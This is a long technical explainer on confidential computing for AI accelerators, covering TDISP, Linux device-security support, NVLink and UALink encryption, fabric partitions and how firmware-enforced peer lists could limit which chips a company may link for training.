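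This gap is small for cloud customers, because the hospital wants to know that the accelerator is genuine, and the accelerator has no secrets of its own to protect from the hospital. The gap is much larger for a rule on permitted peers. Even if every device required mutual authentication, each would authenticate only the processor it is plugged into, not the other accelerators.

### Traffic between two accelerators

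Suppose accelerators A and B are in the same server and A has to send its gradient to B over PCIe. The usual secure route goes through the processor. A encrypts the packet with the key it shares with the processor, which decrypts it, checks that A may write to that address, and encrypts it again with the key it shares with B. A and B never exchange certificates. They can work together because the same virtual machine has accepted both.

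TDISP also has an optional direct route, in which the host sets up an encrypted stream between the two accelerators so that the data does not pass through the processor in readable form. The host security manager authenticates each accelerator separately and has to supply matching keys to both. Neither accelerator has seen the other's certificate, and each uses the key it receives. Intel's 2023 guide rules this route out on Intel's host, partly because direct traffic requires devices to look up memory addresses for themselves, which the host does not allow.

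On PCIe, the host security manager is the only component that has checked both accelerators. If it had a list of permitted pairs, it could refuse to set up keys for any pair not on the list. This would be simpler than building certificate checks into every accelerator. But a manager only covers the devices in its own server, and a training cluster spans thousands of servers. The accelerators would also have to reject unencrypted traffic, or the operator could connect them without going through the manager.

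### What works in late 2026

Support in Linux matters because most AI servers run it. Linux 6.19 was the first version with a common framework for this procedure, and its developers merged the code in December 2025. Three makers had written drivers for their processors, but only AMD's was ready to merge. That driver lets a server open an SPDM session with a device and encrypt the PCIe link. Williams notes that this is useful even without confidential virtual machines, because it may stop someone with a probe from recording the traffic.

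Version 6.19 does not take a device all the way to *running*. AMD's developer Alexey Kardashevskiy (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, lists four phases of work, and the kernel had completed only the first:

1. encrypting the link
2. locking the device and letting the virtual machine accept it
3. giving the device access to protected memory
4. passing certificates and measurements to the virtual machine so that it can judge the device.

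A customer finds out which chip it has in the last phase. In *PCI Device Authentication & Encryption*, a talk in December 2025, Mathieu Poirier said that the framework did not yet support device authentication. Poirier meant that Linux had no way for a virtual machine to decide whether to trust a device. Williams writes that the new code authenticates devices with certificates, but this refers to the signatures that the host security manager checks when it opens the session. For these devices, the kernel's "authenticated" setting shows only that the manager has connected.

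Poirier proposed adding the missing decision between locking and acceptance. A program in the virtual machine would send the device's evidence to an outside verifier. If the verifier approved, the program would receive a certificate endorsing the device, and the kernel would accept the device based on that certificate. An outside body could use the same step to approve particular chips, but this would only restrict customers who chose to comply, because whoever controls the virtual machine can remove the program.

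Progress in later kernels was slow. Kardashevskiy posted AMD's code for the second phase in February 2026. In March, Xu Yilun (2026) posted *PCI/TSM*, a set of 31 changes to bring link encryption to Intel processors, and aimed for Linux 7.1, a target he called "quite aggressive". In July, the Linux kernel's *devsec/tsm* development tree still had a separate branch for the second phase. Williams's (2025) change notes for *drivers/pci/tsm.c*, the framework's central file, show no changes between November 2025 and the fifth test version of Linux 7.2. The file had only placeholders for the steps a virtual machine takes to accept a device.

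A cloud company does not have to wait for the main version of Linux to support the procedure, because chip makers keep modified versions with their own code. Williams (2025), in *PCI/TSM: Core infrastructure for PCI device security*, complained that chip makers were solving the same problems in different ways. The procedure can therefore work on one maker's combination of processor, accelerator and kernel well before it works everywhere.

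The hardware is further along. AMD's EPYC 9005 processors support SEV-TIO, AMD's version of the host's role, and Intel's version is TDX Connect. NVIDIA describes Blackwell as the first GPU with "TEE-I/O", the industry's name for a device's ability to join a confidential virtual machine this way. Arm's version was at an earlier stage in July 2025, when Aneesh Kumar K.V posted the Linux code for comment in *ARM CCA Device Assignment support*.

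Even where all the parts are in place, moving a running virtual machine to another server remains difficult. Cloud companies like to do this, for example to repair the first server. The accelerator on the new server is a different chip with a different certificate, so the virtual machine has to check and accept it without interrupting the work. The Linux Plumbers Conference's *Discussion: TDISP, VM migration, and paravisors* (2025) listed this among the unsolved difficulties, along with deciding whether a device is trustworthy. Restricting accelerators to a fixed set of chips would make migration harder, because the new accelerator would also have to belong to the right group.

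## How does NVLink encryption on Blackwell work?

On NVIDIA's Blackwell servers, each GPU can encrypt what it sends over NVLink, using cipher hardware in the link. This works for up to eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA has not published how the GPUs get their keys or whether they check each other's certificates. Software run by the operator decides which GPUs can communicate. Any rule about which GPUs may work together depends on these details, because GPUs in the same server exchange most of their data over NVLink.

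### Hopper's Protected PCIe mode

At first, a confidential virtual machine could have only one Hopper GPU. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) lists the 44 keys that an H100 in this single-GPU mode derives from its session with the driver, the software that controls the GPU from inside the virtual machine. All 44 protect traffic between the GPU and the CPU, so none is for traffic to another GPU.

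NVIDIA then added a mode called Protected PCIe, in which one customer gets a whole board of eight GPUs and four NVLink switches. The CPU still exchanges encrypted data with the GPUs, but the GPUs send each other unencrypted data over NVLink. NVIDIA wrote in its announcement that it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance.

Protected PCIe relies on one customer having all eight GPUs on the board, so that no other customer's software can reach the links. The customer's attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. These measures do not stop physical attacks, and Gu and colleagues point out that someone who intercepts traffic at a switch or on a link might read or change it. The mode can also be wasteful, because a customer who needs two GPUs has to take all eight.

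Protected PCIe is of little use for restricting which GPUs can work together, because there is no link key to withhold from an unapproved GPU.

### Encryption in the link

Blackwell has hardware that encrypts and decrypts NVLink traffic at close to the link's full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. Different customers can therefore use different GPUs on the same board.

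Software support for NVLink encryption came later than the Blackwell chips. In its August 2025 notes for driver release 580, NVIDIA (2025) still limited each confidential virtual machine to one Blackwell GPU and described this limit as temporary. Around then, a customer on the forum complained that NVLink did not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, and learned that support would come in a later release. The customer later confirmed that NVLink encryption worked on eight-GPU B200 servers with driver release 590. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists the B200 and the newer B300 as supporting NVLink encryption across up to eight GPUs.

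Setting up a group of GPUs for a customer involves these steps:

1. The operator's software tells the NVLink switches which GPUs may communicate.
2. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine and assigns those GPUs to it.
3. The driver in the virtual machine opens an SPDM session with each GPU and agrees on a session key.
4. The customer checks each GPU's certificates and attestation report.
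5. The customer marks the GPUs as ready, and they begin to accept work.

The session keys in the third step protect traffic between the CPU and each GPU. NVIDIA has not published when the GPUs get their NVLink keys.

In the sequence that Nertney and Mandakolathur give, the driver and GPU first agree on a key, and attestation then determines whether the GPU may run programs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) instead describes the GPU as releasing its session keys only after attestation succeeds. The attestation check is optional, since users can mark a GPU as ready by hand, according to the notes for release 580.

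### What NVIDIA has not published

Gu and colleagues complain of a "scarcity of detailed specifications" for NVIDIA's confidential computing, and details of NVLink encryption are especially scarce. Even the cipher is not entirely clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA uses 256-bit AES-GCM on every path into and out of the GPU. This presumably includes NVLink on Blackwell, but the claim cannot be literally true of every mode, since the same paper describes Hopper's NVLink traffic as unencrypted.

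Four other questions have no public answer:

| Question about Blackwell's NVLink | Answer | Why it matters for a rule on peers |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the link keys come from? | Unknown | Whoever hands out the keys decides which GPUs can join |
| Does each pair of GPUs have its own key, or does the group share one? | Unknown | To remove a GPU from a group with a shared key, all the others need a new key |
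| Can the switches read the data? | Unknown | If they can, they also have keys, and the rule has to cover them |
| Does a GPU verify its peer's certificate? | Unknown | If it does not, it cannot tell a permitted peer from any other GPU with the right key |

At least two designs are plausible. In one, each pair of GPUs runs its own key exchange, and each GPU checks the other's certificate and signature. In the other, the driver sends matching keys to all the GPUs through the sessions it already has with them. The host security manager sends keys to two accelerators on PCIe in much the same way. A customer would see encrypted NVLink traffic with either design.

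The first design would suit a rule on permitted peers much better. NVIDIA could add a list of permitted peers to the GPU's signed firmware, which the operator cannot change. In the second design, the driver would determine which GPUs receive keys. An operator that uses its own chips controls the driver, and NVIDIA publishes the source code of the part that runs in the operating system's kernel. The operator could rewrite that part to give keys to any GPU.

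Gu and colleagues argue that confidential computing on several GPUs requires a key for each pair, or 28 keys for eight GPUs. But they were working out how Hopper might do this. In their scheme, the sending GPU encrypts the data and leaves it in a small unprotected area of memory, and the receiving GPU copies and decrypts it. Blackwell encrypts data in the link instead, so their argument is only weak evidence about Blackwell's keys.

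It is also hard to guess whether the switches can read the data. End-to-end encryption between GPUs, which would prevent this, would be safer for the customer. But NVIDIA's switches can reduce traffic by adding up gradients from several GPUs as the data passes through, and a switch normally has to read numbers to add them. NVIDIA may turn this feature off in confidential mode or give keys to the switches.

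### The fabric manager and its partitions

Regardless of the keys, a GPU can reach only the peers to which the switches will carry its traffic. The *fabric manager*, a program that normally runs on the operator's side, controls which peers those are. In its guide to the program, first issued in 2019, NVIDIA defines a *partition* as a group of GPUs that may communicate directly over NVLink. On Blackwell, the fabric manager handles partitions and the GPUs' side of the routing. A companion program, the NVLink Subnet Manager, writes the switches' routing tables, which determine where each switch sends the data it receives.

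Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested how this works with confidential computing on a server with eight B300 GPUs and two switches. They describe their results as the first public measurements of this mode. The fabric manager offered 15 partitions:

- one with all eight GPUs
- two with four GPUs
- four with two GPUs
- eight with one GPU.

The operator can only choose combinations that are on this menu. Eight GPUs can form 28 different pairs, but only four of those pairs are partitions. In an example from Kubernetes' *Fabric Manager partitioning*, a guide for software that assigns GPUs to jobs, a job can have GPUs 1 and 2 together, or 3 and 4, but not 1 and 3. This closely resembles a fixed set of permitted peers, but NVIDIA's purpose is to divide a server between customers, and the operator can switch between partitions at any time. Yin and Wang found that turning a partition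 on or off took 10 to 20 seconds.

They then ran two confidential virtual machines at once, with two GPUs each. Each detected only its own two GPUs, and neither had access to the network devices that manage the switches. The driver reported that NVLink encryption was on, and the GPUs in a two-GPU virtual machine exchanged data directly over NVLink.

This is good evidence that two customers can share a board in normal use, but Yin and Wang did not attack the isolation or probe a link to confirm the encryption. They also tested larger groups of GPUs less. With four GPUs, the links came up correctly, but a software problem prevented a test with real work. With eight, a bug in the fabric manager interfered with testing. The forum customer's report of a working eight-GPU server suggests that the hardware was not the cause.

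### What a customer cannot check

A customer on this server can verify its virtual machine, the certificate and firmware of each GPU, and whether confidential mode is on. It can also look up which GPUs its virtual machine reaches over NVLink. According to Yin and Wang, the customer cannot verify which fabric manager program the operator is running, how the operator has configured it, or what is in the switches' routing tables. They call this the *fabric-attestation gap*. Hopper's Protected PCIe mode at least included the switches in the attestation.

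The gap matters more to a hospital if the switches can read its data, because the hospital is then trusting equipment it cannot check. If the switches cannot read the data, a dishonest operator could still send the hospital's traffic to the wrong place, but whoever received it would have only ciphertext.

The gap is serious in either case for a rule on permitted peers, because the routing tables are the closest thing NVLink has to a list of them. Suppose a rule limits groups to four GPUs. An operator could set up two partitions of four and send the regulator a valid attestation report from each of the eight GPUs. It could then turn off both partitions and turn on the partition of eight, all within about a minute. New reports would not reveal the change, because they do not include the routing. The virtual machine would detect eight GPUs, but the operator controls it and could misreport the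 number.

Yin and Wang suggest running the fabric manager in a virtual machine that can be attested, and signing the routing state. In the longer term, they suggest a check on the switches similar to TDISP. These changes would let a customer or regulator see which partition was active when an attestation report was made. A regulator would still need frequent reports, since a partition can change in seconds. The reports could reveal a violation but not prevent it, because the operator would still choose the partition. Prevention would require the switches or GPUs to reject any partition that lacked the regulator's signature.

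On these servers, the circuit board currently limits how many GPUs NVLink can connect more firmly than the software does. Operators could join two boards of the older A100 GPUs over NVLink to make a group of 16. NVIDIA's guide states that the H100, B200 and B300 boards do not support this, so no partition can exceed eight GPUs. Larger groups have to use the data-centre network, which NVLink encryption does not cover.

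### Racks of 72 GPUs

In NVIDIA's rack systems, NVLink connects GPUs in different servers. The 72 GPUs in a GB200 NVL72, a Blackwell rack, are divided among trays, each of which is a separate server with a few GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*, all 72 GPUs start in one partition, and the cluster's administrator can create smaller ones. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* describes partitions as hardware isolation domains. Trays in different partitions cannot connect to each other over NVLink.

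By default, a GPU in an NVIDIA rack needs a reset when it changes partition, which makes it harder to carry data between groups in the GPU's memory. In January 2026, NVIDIA's driver notes, *Version 582.16(Windows)* (2026), introduced a "Trusted" mode in which GPUs can change partition and start work without a reset. The operator chooses between the two modes in the fabric manager's configuration file. Trusted mode is convenient for a company that trusts all its users, but a regulator would want to stop the operator from choosing it.

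Blackwell's encrypted mode covers at most eight GPUs in one virtual machine. NVIDIA's current rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, is its first to extend confidential computing to all the rack's CPUs and GPUs and the NVLink connections between them, with encryption on every bus (StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*). Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the rack has since entered production and provides hardware-level attestation. It also names eleven cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave.

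The public evidence does not fully support VentureBeat's conclusion that customers can now verify their cloud systems cryptographically instead of trusting the provider's contract. NVIDIA has not said whether Rubin's attestation includes the fabric manager and the routing tables, so the gap that Yin and Wang found on Blackwell may or may not remain. The four questions about keys, switches and certificates are unanswered for Rubin too.

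The rack's design rules out the simplest way of distributing keys. On an eight-GPU server, one driver has a session with every GPU and could give them all their NVLink keys. In a rack, the GPUs are spread over many servers, each with its own operating system and driver, so either GPUs in different servers must agree on keys with each other or a service for the whole rack must supply them. Such a service would be well suited to enforcing a limit on peers, since it would handle the GPUs' requests for keys. But if the operator ran it without any outside check, it would have the same weakness as the fabric manager.

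Even a perfect limit inside the rack would leave most of a large cluster uncovered. NVIDIA is helping to build a data centre with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, which would fill about 380 of these racks. NVIDIA offers separate encryption for the network between racks.

### UALink

NVLink's main open rival is Ultra Accelerator Link (UALink), a standard for connecting up to 1,024 accelerators. Its developers include AMD, Google, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. According to Synopsys' *Securing UALink*, they originally left security out of the standard because they expected other layers of the system to provide it, but added a security feature called UALinkSec starting with draft version 0.7.

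*Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification* (Kalyanasundharam, 2025) answers for UALink some of the questions that NVIDIA leaves open for NVLink. UALinkSec encrypts traffic from one accelerator to the other, through any switches in between. It is meant to protect data from the switches, their owner, other customers and anyone with a probe. The customer's trusted environment, such as a confidential virtual machine, configures it.

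Synopsys, which sells a ready-made UALinkSec circuit to chip makers, describes encryption as mandatory and authentication as optional in *UALinkSec_200 Security Module*. "Authentication" here means only checking the tag that reveals tampering, not proving a chip's identity. Kalyanasundharam describes what UALinkSec provides "when enabled", so a system can apparently run without UALinkSec, and encryption is mandatory only on links that use it.

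UALink's version of partitions is called *Virtual Pods*. Software on each switch divides the switch's ports into non-overlapping groups, and an accelerator can communicate only with others in its group. A central program, the Pod Controller, manages the groups. As with NVLink, this software would normally belong to the operator. Kalyanasundharam's example rack has a Trusted Platform Module (a security chip that can sign reports about software) beside each switch. Such a chip could help close UALink's version of the fabric-attestation gap, but Kalyanasundharam does not describe a report that covers the Virtual Pods.

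UALink is therefore more open than NVLink about who sets up the encryption, but the customer does this, so an AI company with its own accelerators could encrypt the links between any of them.

Version 2.0 of UALink adds computation inside the network, according to Converge Digest's *UALink 2.0 Adds In-Network Compute, Chiplet Support, and 200G Performance*. This makes the role of the switches less clear. A UALink switch that adds up gradients would probably need keys, as NVIDIA's switches might, and a rule on peers would then have to cover the switch too.

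## Could today's secured links refuse an unauthorised chip?

Today's links cannot keep out a chip that the operator wants to connect. Their checks protect customers, and a company that owns its chips can pass or skip all of them. But Blackwell GPUs already contain much of the hardware needed to refuse an unauthorised chip, and NVIDIA could probably add some of what is missing through new firmware.

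### When the operator is the adversary

Confidential computing works because the customer wants it on. Its design can let the operator switch it on or off, since a cloud company that turned off the protection would lose customers such as hospitals.

Under a rule on permitted peers, no customer insists on the protection by withholding its data. The regulator wants the protection on but sends no data to the chips, so it has nothing to withhold. An AI company that runs its own chips is both host and customer, and would rather have the protection off. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) says the security challenge "differs fundamentally" between protecting an owner's chips from outsiders and restricting what the owner does with them.

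| Feature | What it does for the hospital | What it does when a rule binds the chips' owner |
|---|---|---|
| On/off setting | The hospital checks that it is on | The owner can turn it off |
| Device certificate | Shows that the GPU is genuine | Shows the same for every GPU that NVIDIA has made |
| Attestation report | Reveals old firmware or unsafe settings | The owner receives the report and can ignore it |
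| Session key | The GPU agrees it with the hospital's driver, out of the host's sight | The owner runs the driver and can agree a key with any GPU |
| Isolation from the host | Hides the hospital's work from the cloud company | Hides the owner's work from a regulator |
| Secure boot | Lets only NVIDIA's firmware run | Works just as well |

Isolation could make a regulator's job harder. As Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters, which could otherwise help an inspector infer what the GPU is doing. It also restricts the server's management processor to basic information about the card's health.

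Secure boot is the useful exception because it already restricts what a chip's owner can do. A company can buy a GPU outright and still be unable to run its own firmware on it. The owner could easily remove a check on peer chips if it were in the driver, but not if it were in the signed firmware.

The reversal also helps the regulator in one way. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner who wants to escape a restriction may have to modify thousands of chips, whereas a thief may need to break into only one to steal a model.

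NVIDIA's GPUs already limit which peers can share memory. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, a program in a protected mode cannot pass memory handles, the references that give others access to its memory, outside the trusted boundary. But that boundary surrounds the customer's own virtual machine, and an owner can assign more GPUs to it.

### Adding a ninth chip today

Suppose a rule permits a company to link eight particular GPUs, numbered 1 to 8. The company wants to add GPU 9, a genuine GPU of the same model. NVIDIA's eight-GPU boards have no NVLink connection for a ninth, so the GPUs are in a larger rack, which the company owns and runs. NVIDIA has not published how its current rack distributes keys, so the steps below follow what is known about Blackwell and allow for either way of supplying the keys.

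1. The company's administrator puts GPU 9 in the same partition as the others, and the switches begin to carry its traffic.
2. The driver opens an SPDM session with GPU 9, which presents its certificates and signs a random number. Both are valid because the chip is genuine.
3. GPU 9 sends an attestation report. Its firmware is current and confidential mode is on, so it passes.
4. GPU 9 obtains keys for NVLink. If software hands them out, the company's own software does so. If the GPUs agree keys in pairs, GPU 1 examines GPU 9's certificate and finds NVIDIA's valid signature.
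5. GPU 9 starts exchanging gradients with the others, and every message passes the tag check.

Confidential computing is working as designed. Its checks test whether GPU 9 is genuine and safely configured, but not whether it belongs to the group. The encryption also hides the violation, since an inspector probing the link would record only ciphertext.

The company could also turn the encryption off. In clusters that run containerised software, an administrator can label each server "on", "off" or "ppcie" (Hopper's Protected PCIe mode), according to NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode*. A server's label overrides the default, which is "on". For individual machines, Lenovo Press gives instructions for using a command-line tool to change a GPU's mode and then reset the GPU. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* has a section for the "Host OS Administrator", who works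 for the operator.

With the mode off, all nine GPUs can exchange unencrypted data at full speed. A new attestation report would show the change, but the GPUs work whether or not anybody asks for one.

Cluster-management software could in principle count the GPUs and flag the ninth, but the company runs that software. O'Gara and colleagues name three NVIDIA programs that already have detailed information about a cluster's configuration, and suggest that such software may be the easiest solution for a cooperative operator. They doubt that a regulator could make it compulsory without leaving cheap ways to tamper with it. Data centres also mix equipment from several suppliers, each with its own tools.

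### The same nine chips with a member list

Now suppose that each GPU holds a list of members 1 to 8, signed by an authority that the GPU's firmware recognises. The firmware gives session keys only to GPUs on the list. Petrie and Aarne describe a protocol, *encrypted cluster formation*, that works in much this way. In their design it runs on a *guarantee processor*, a small trusted processor attached to each accelerator. With the signed list added, it would treat the nine GPUs as follows:

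1. The company declares which GPUs will send data to which, and includes GPU 9.
2. GPU 1 reads the declaration and finds that it should send data to GPUs 2 to 9.
3. It looks for their public keys in the signed list. GPUs 2 to 8 are there, but GPU 9 is not.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the cipher hardware for its outgoing traffic.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key for each of GPUs 2 to 8, using that GPU's public key, and sends out the seven copies.
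6. GPUs 2 to 8 decrypt their copies, check that GPU 1 is on their own lists, and load the key for incoming traffic.

The other members do the same, so the group has eight session keys, one for each sender. The company can still route the group's traffic to GPU 9, but GPU 9 cannot decrypt it. Its valid certificate doesn't help, because the members no longer accept a chip just for being genuine.

The signed list is an important change to the published protocol. In Petrie and Aarne's version, each chip can either request permission from an outside authority or look up its peers in a local table, typically supplied by the manufacturer. A manufacturer's table would list every genuine chip, including GPU 9, so a chip that used it would accept GPU 9. The authority therefore has to cut the table down to the permitted members.

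The receiver's check in the last step is optional in the protocol, but a peer rule requires it. Without the check, GPU 9 could generate its own session key, encrypt it for the eight members and send them data they would accept. GPU 9 still could not read their replies, but the company could supply it with data by a slower route.

Using one key for each sender suits AI training because a chip often sends the same data to many others and can then encrypt the data only once. But every member of the group holds the keys of all the others. If the company broke into GPU 8 and extracted its keys, GPU 9 could read everything the group sends and impersonate any member.

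Petrie and Aarne would also give any switch that adds up gradients a guarantee processor and make the switch a full participant. The authority would then have to list these switches as well as GPUs.

### What current chips lack

The company could try to get around the member list by turning encryption off, changing the software that performs the check, or offering GPU 9 an unencrypted connection. It could also restore an old list that included GPU 9, or reinstall firmware from before the rule. A chip that enforces the rule has to prevent all of these.

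NVIDIA has not published enough about its GPUs to show which of these protections new firmware could add, so most of the answers below are inferences from features that NVIDIA or others have described.

| Requirement | Could firmware supply it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption that the owner cannot turn off | Probably on Blackwell, but Hopper needs new silicon | Inference from NVIDIA's descriptions |
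| A peer check inside the chip | Possibly, if firmware can control the NVLink keys | Inference |
| No unencrypted connection at full speed | Probably, though silicon would be harder to tamper with | Inference |
| Protected storage for the rule | Probably for small groups, but not for very large ones | Petrie's estimate of free storage, and inference |
| No return to older firmware | Yes, on chips that already have rollback protection | Petrie |

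Perhaps the easiest change is for NVIDIA to make encryption permanent by releasing firmware without the "off" setting. Confidential mode currently needs particular Intel or AMD processors and disables tools that developers use to speed up their programs. But a peer rule needs only encrypted links and the check, so the firmware could make these permanent and leave the rest optional. NVIDIA already separates some of these features in a development mode, which, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, keeps all the encryption running but gives programmers access to the performance counters.

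The peer check needs a processor that the owner cannot reprogram. Petrie and Aarne report that each NVIDIA GPU contains 10 to 40 small processor cores, some of which form a system processor with access to everything in the GPU. Signed firmware on these cores could probably exchange certificates with other GPUs and search a list. Once the firmware loads, hardware prevents anyone from changing it until the next reset.

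It is less clear whether this firmware can control the NVLink keys. If the driver has to send the keys through the firmware, the firmware can reject those for GPU 9. If the driver can write them straight into the link's cipher hardware, the firmware would have to block that access, which some designs might not allow without new silicon.

Permanent encryption would not be enough if a GPU also accepted unencrypted traffic, as ordinary PCIe devices do. The simplest solution is for firmware to keep an NVLink port closed until the chip at the other end has passed the check. But most proposed rules allow slow traffic with chips outside the permitted group, so the GPU would also need to limit the speed of that traffic. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for its NVLink and PCIe traffic.

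Firmware could use these counters to enforce an average. A Rubin GPU's NVLink carries 3 TB/s in total, or 1.5 TB/s each way. If the firmware read a counter every millisecond, the GPU could send at most about 1.5 GB before the firmware noticed. The firmware would then have to close the port for about 1.5 seconds to bring the average down to 1 GB/s. But Ansari considers such counters the weakest basis for governing chips against an adversary, because they are intended for debugging. A limiter built into the port would be harder to defeat.

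### Storing the list and blocking old firmware

A signature stops the company from editing the list, but the company could still restore an old list because its signature is still valid. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, discusses this problem for a different mechanism, in which a chip stops working unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. An owner who can write to the chip's memory could restore the memory to its state before the chip used the licence, and use the licence again.

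His solution is a counter that can only go up, made from tiny fuses in the chip. The chip counts by blowing fuses, which nobody is supposed to be able to restore. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuses. The identities of eight GPUs, at 256 bits each, would take up 2,048 bits and might not fit. But the fuses only need to record the list's version number. The list itself can stay in ordinary memory, and the GPU would reject any list older than the version recorded in the fuses.

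If each new list uses up one fuse, the number of fuses limits how often the membership can change. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected ones, or at most about 360. If every fault meant a new GPU and a new list, 100 fuses would give the following results:

- A group of 64 GPUs would need a new list about every 37 days, so the fuses would last for about ten years.
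- A group of 16,000 would need nearly seven new lists a day and would use up the fuses in about two weeks.

These figures overstate the problem, because many faults do not require a new GPU and an authority could replace several GPUs in one update. Very large groups would probably still need a bigger protected memory, which would require new silicon. Petrie proposes that chips without such memory instead request approval every time they start. Each request contains a random number, so an old approval will not work. This method needs no stored history, but the chips would depend on the regulator at every restart.

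A similar counter, called a ratchet, prevents a return to older firmware. The chip records the lowest version it may run and rejects anything lower. Petrie finds in NVIDIA's public documentation that the H100 has rollback protection, and Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the attacks that Hopper and Blackwell should withstand.

The ratchet helps only after somebody has moved it. GPUs that NVIDIA has already sold will keep running their current firmware until their owners install the new version, and the company in the example has no reason to install it. If all nine of its GPUs still run the old firmware, none of them will check the list. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of buying more chips. He also wants attestation reports to include the ratchet's position, so an owner can prove it has given up the old firmware.

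If NVIDIA signs a firmware release with a flaw in the peer check, owners could undermine the rule for years by continuing to use that release on any chip whose ratchet still allows it. The compulsory updates that Petrie and colleagues propose would force owners to install the corrected version.

### How long would the changes take?

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a chip maker could develop a prototype of his licensing firmware in three months and a more robust version in six. A peer check would probably take longer, because it has to work between many chips and their switches without interrupting a training run, whereas a licence concerns only one chip at a time. Only NVIDIA could release a peer check for its GPUs, since they reject firmware from anyone else.

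New silicon would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add new hardware to all the leading accelerator designs. Older chips would then remain useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If the work began now, chips with the new hardware would displace the others between about 2030 and 2034.

Their quicker option is to replace the network card that connects an accelerator to the data-centre network. A trusted card could encrypt and route data, and might take two to four years to deploy. The card would not keep out GPU 9, which is in the same rack as the others and reaches them over NVLink instead. But it could stop the company from combining several racks, so it suits a rule that treats each rack as one unit.

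Software on the CPU would be quicker still, and confidential computing can already provide evidence of which program ran. But Petrie and Aarne note that this does not stop a developer from running a different program without the check.

### Random challenges instead of full encryption

For chips without enough hardware to encrypt all their traffic, O'Gara and colleagues suggest authentication challenges at random times, which they expect to be less secure than encrypting everything. For example, GPU 1 could send a random number over the link and disconnect unless it received a member's signature on that number.

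The company could defeat this by labelling GPU 9's traffic as GPU 8's and letting GPU 8 answer the challenges. GPU 1 could verify that a permitted GPU was available to sign, but not which GPU had sent the data. Full encryption prevents this because every message needs a tag that only a holder of the session key can produce. Petrie and colleagues warn that random challenges are probably more complex and more open to unexpected attacks.

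Petrie and Aarne describe a better version that checks random pieces of the traffic itself:

1. Two chips share a key and a secret random seed.
2. The seed determines which blocks of data will carry a genuine authentication tag. The other blocks carry a fake tag.
3. The receiver checks a random selection of the genuine tags.

GPU 9 does not have the key, so it cannot make genuine tags, and it does not know which blocks the receiver will check. Suppose that the receiver checks one block in every 1,000 and each block contains 256 bytes. If GPU 9 sends 10,000 blocks, its chance of avoiding every check is

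0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005,

or about one in 22,000. Those blocks contain only 2.6 MB, which a Rubin GPU sends over NVLink in less than two microseconds. GPU 9 would therefore have almost no chance of sending the group a useful amount of data unnoticed.

Petrie and Aarne are more pessimistic about this method because they also want chips to exchange records, such as how much computation has gone into a model. An attacker might need to change only one block of such a record, and would usually go undetected. They suggest always authenticating the most important blocks. This problem matters less for a peer rule, which has to stop large transfers rather than single changes.

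Its bigger weakness for a peer rule is that the data travels unencrypted. GPU 9 could not send data to the group over NVLink, but it could read everything the company routed to it. It could keep an up-to-date copy of the model, calculate its own gradients and return them by a slower route. Full encryption would also prevent GPU 9 from keeping that copy.

The method also requires the cipher hardware to run all the time, because changes in its activity could reveal which blocks have genuine tags. A receiver that finds a bad tag should not always react immediately, or the company could use a spare device to learn which changes escape detection.

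Blackwell can already encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, so random checks would add little. They are more relevant to Hopper, whose NVLink has no cipher hardware. But Hopper probably could not add tags to NVLink traffic without help from ordinary GPU programs, which the owner controls. Firmware could perhaps issue the simpler identity challenges instead, but the company could answer those through GPU 8.

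### How ready is the technology?

Ansari's survey of 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI, from April 2026, gives interconnect limits two ratings. The table compares them with related mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Rating | Definition of the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist |
| Limits on cluster size from outside the chip | Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research |
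| Attestation based on existing commercial hardware | Near-term | Same |
| Attestation secure enough for governance | Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype |
| Networking limits inside the chip | Speculative | A concept without a clear path to implementation |

Ansari's lowest rating seems too harsh for a fixed list of eight GPUs. Ansari takes the more cautious view wherever sources disagree, and states that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support work across several GPUs. But NVIDIA had described encrypted NVLink for up to eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, and secure boot, device certificates and rollback protection are already in products. Nobody appears to have combined these features into a peer check, so "requires R&D" would fit Ansari's definitions better.

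Ansari is sceptical partly about how useful link restrictions would be, even if the technology were ready, because new training methods need less communication between chips. "Speculative" is a fairer description of a cap on the total number of chips in a data centre, because a GPU cannot reliably count them.

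## How would keys be put into chips, replaced and withdrawn?

Chip makers already put a key into every AI chip that supports attestation, so a rule on permitted peers would need little new factory equipment. Withdrawing a chip's permission to connect is much harder, because the operator controls every message that reaches the chip. Replacing a key that the maker has fused into silicon is nearly impossible, which would be a serious problem if someone broke the cryptographic algorithm it relies on.

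### The keys and their lifetimes

Some keys last as long as the chip, and others only until the next restart.

| Key | What it does | Where it comes from | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity key | Proves which physical chip this is | The maker burns it into fuses | The life of the chip |
| Attestation key | Signs reports on firmware and settings | The GPU derives it at startup from measurements of its earliest firmware and its fuses | Until those measurements change |
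| Maker's certificate keys | Sign the certificates that vouch for identity keys | The maker keeps them | Usually many years |
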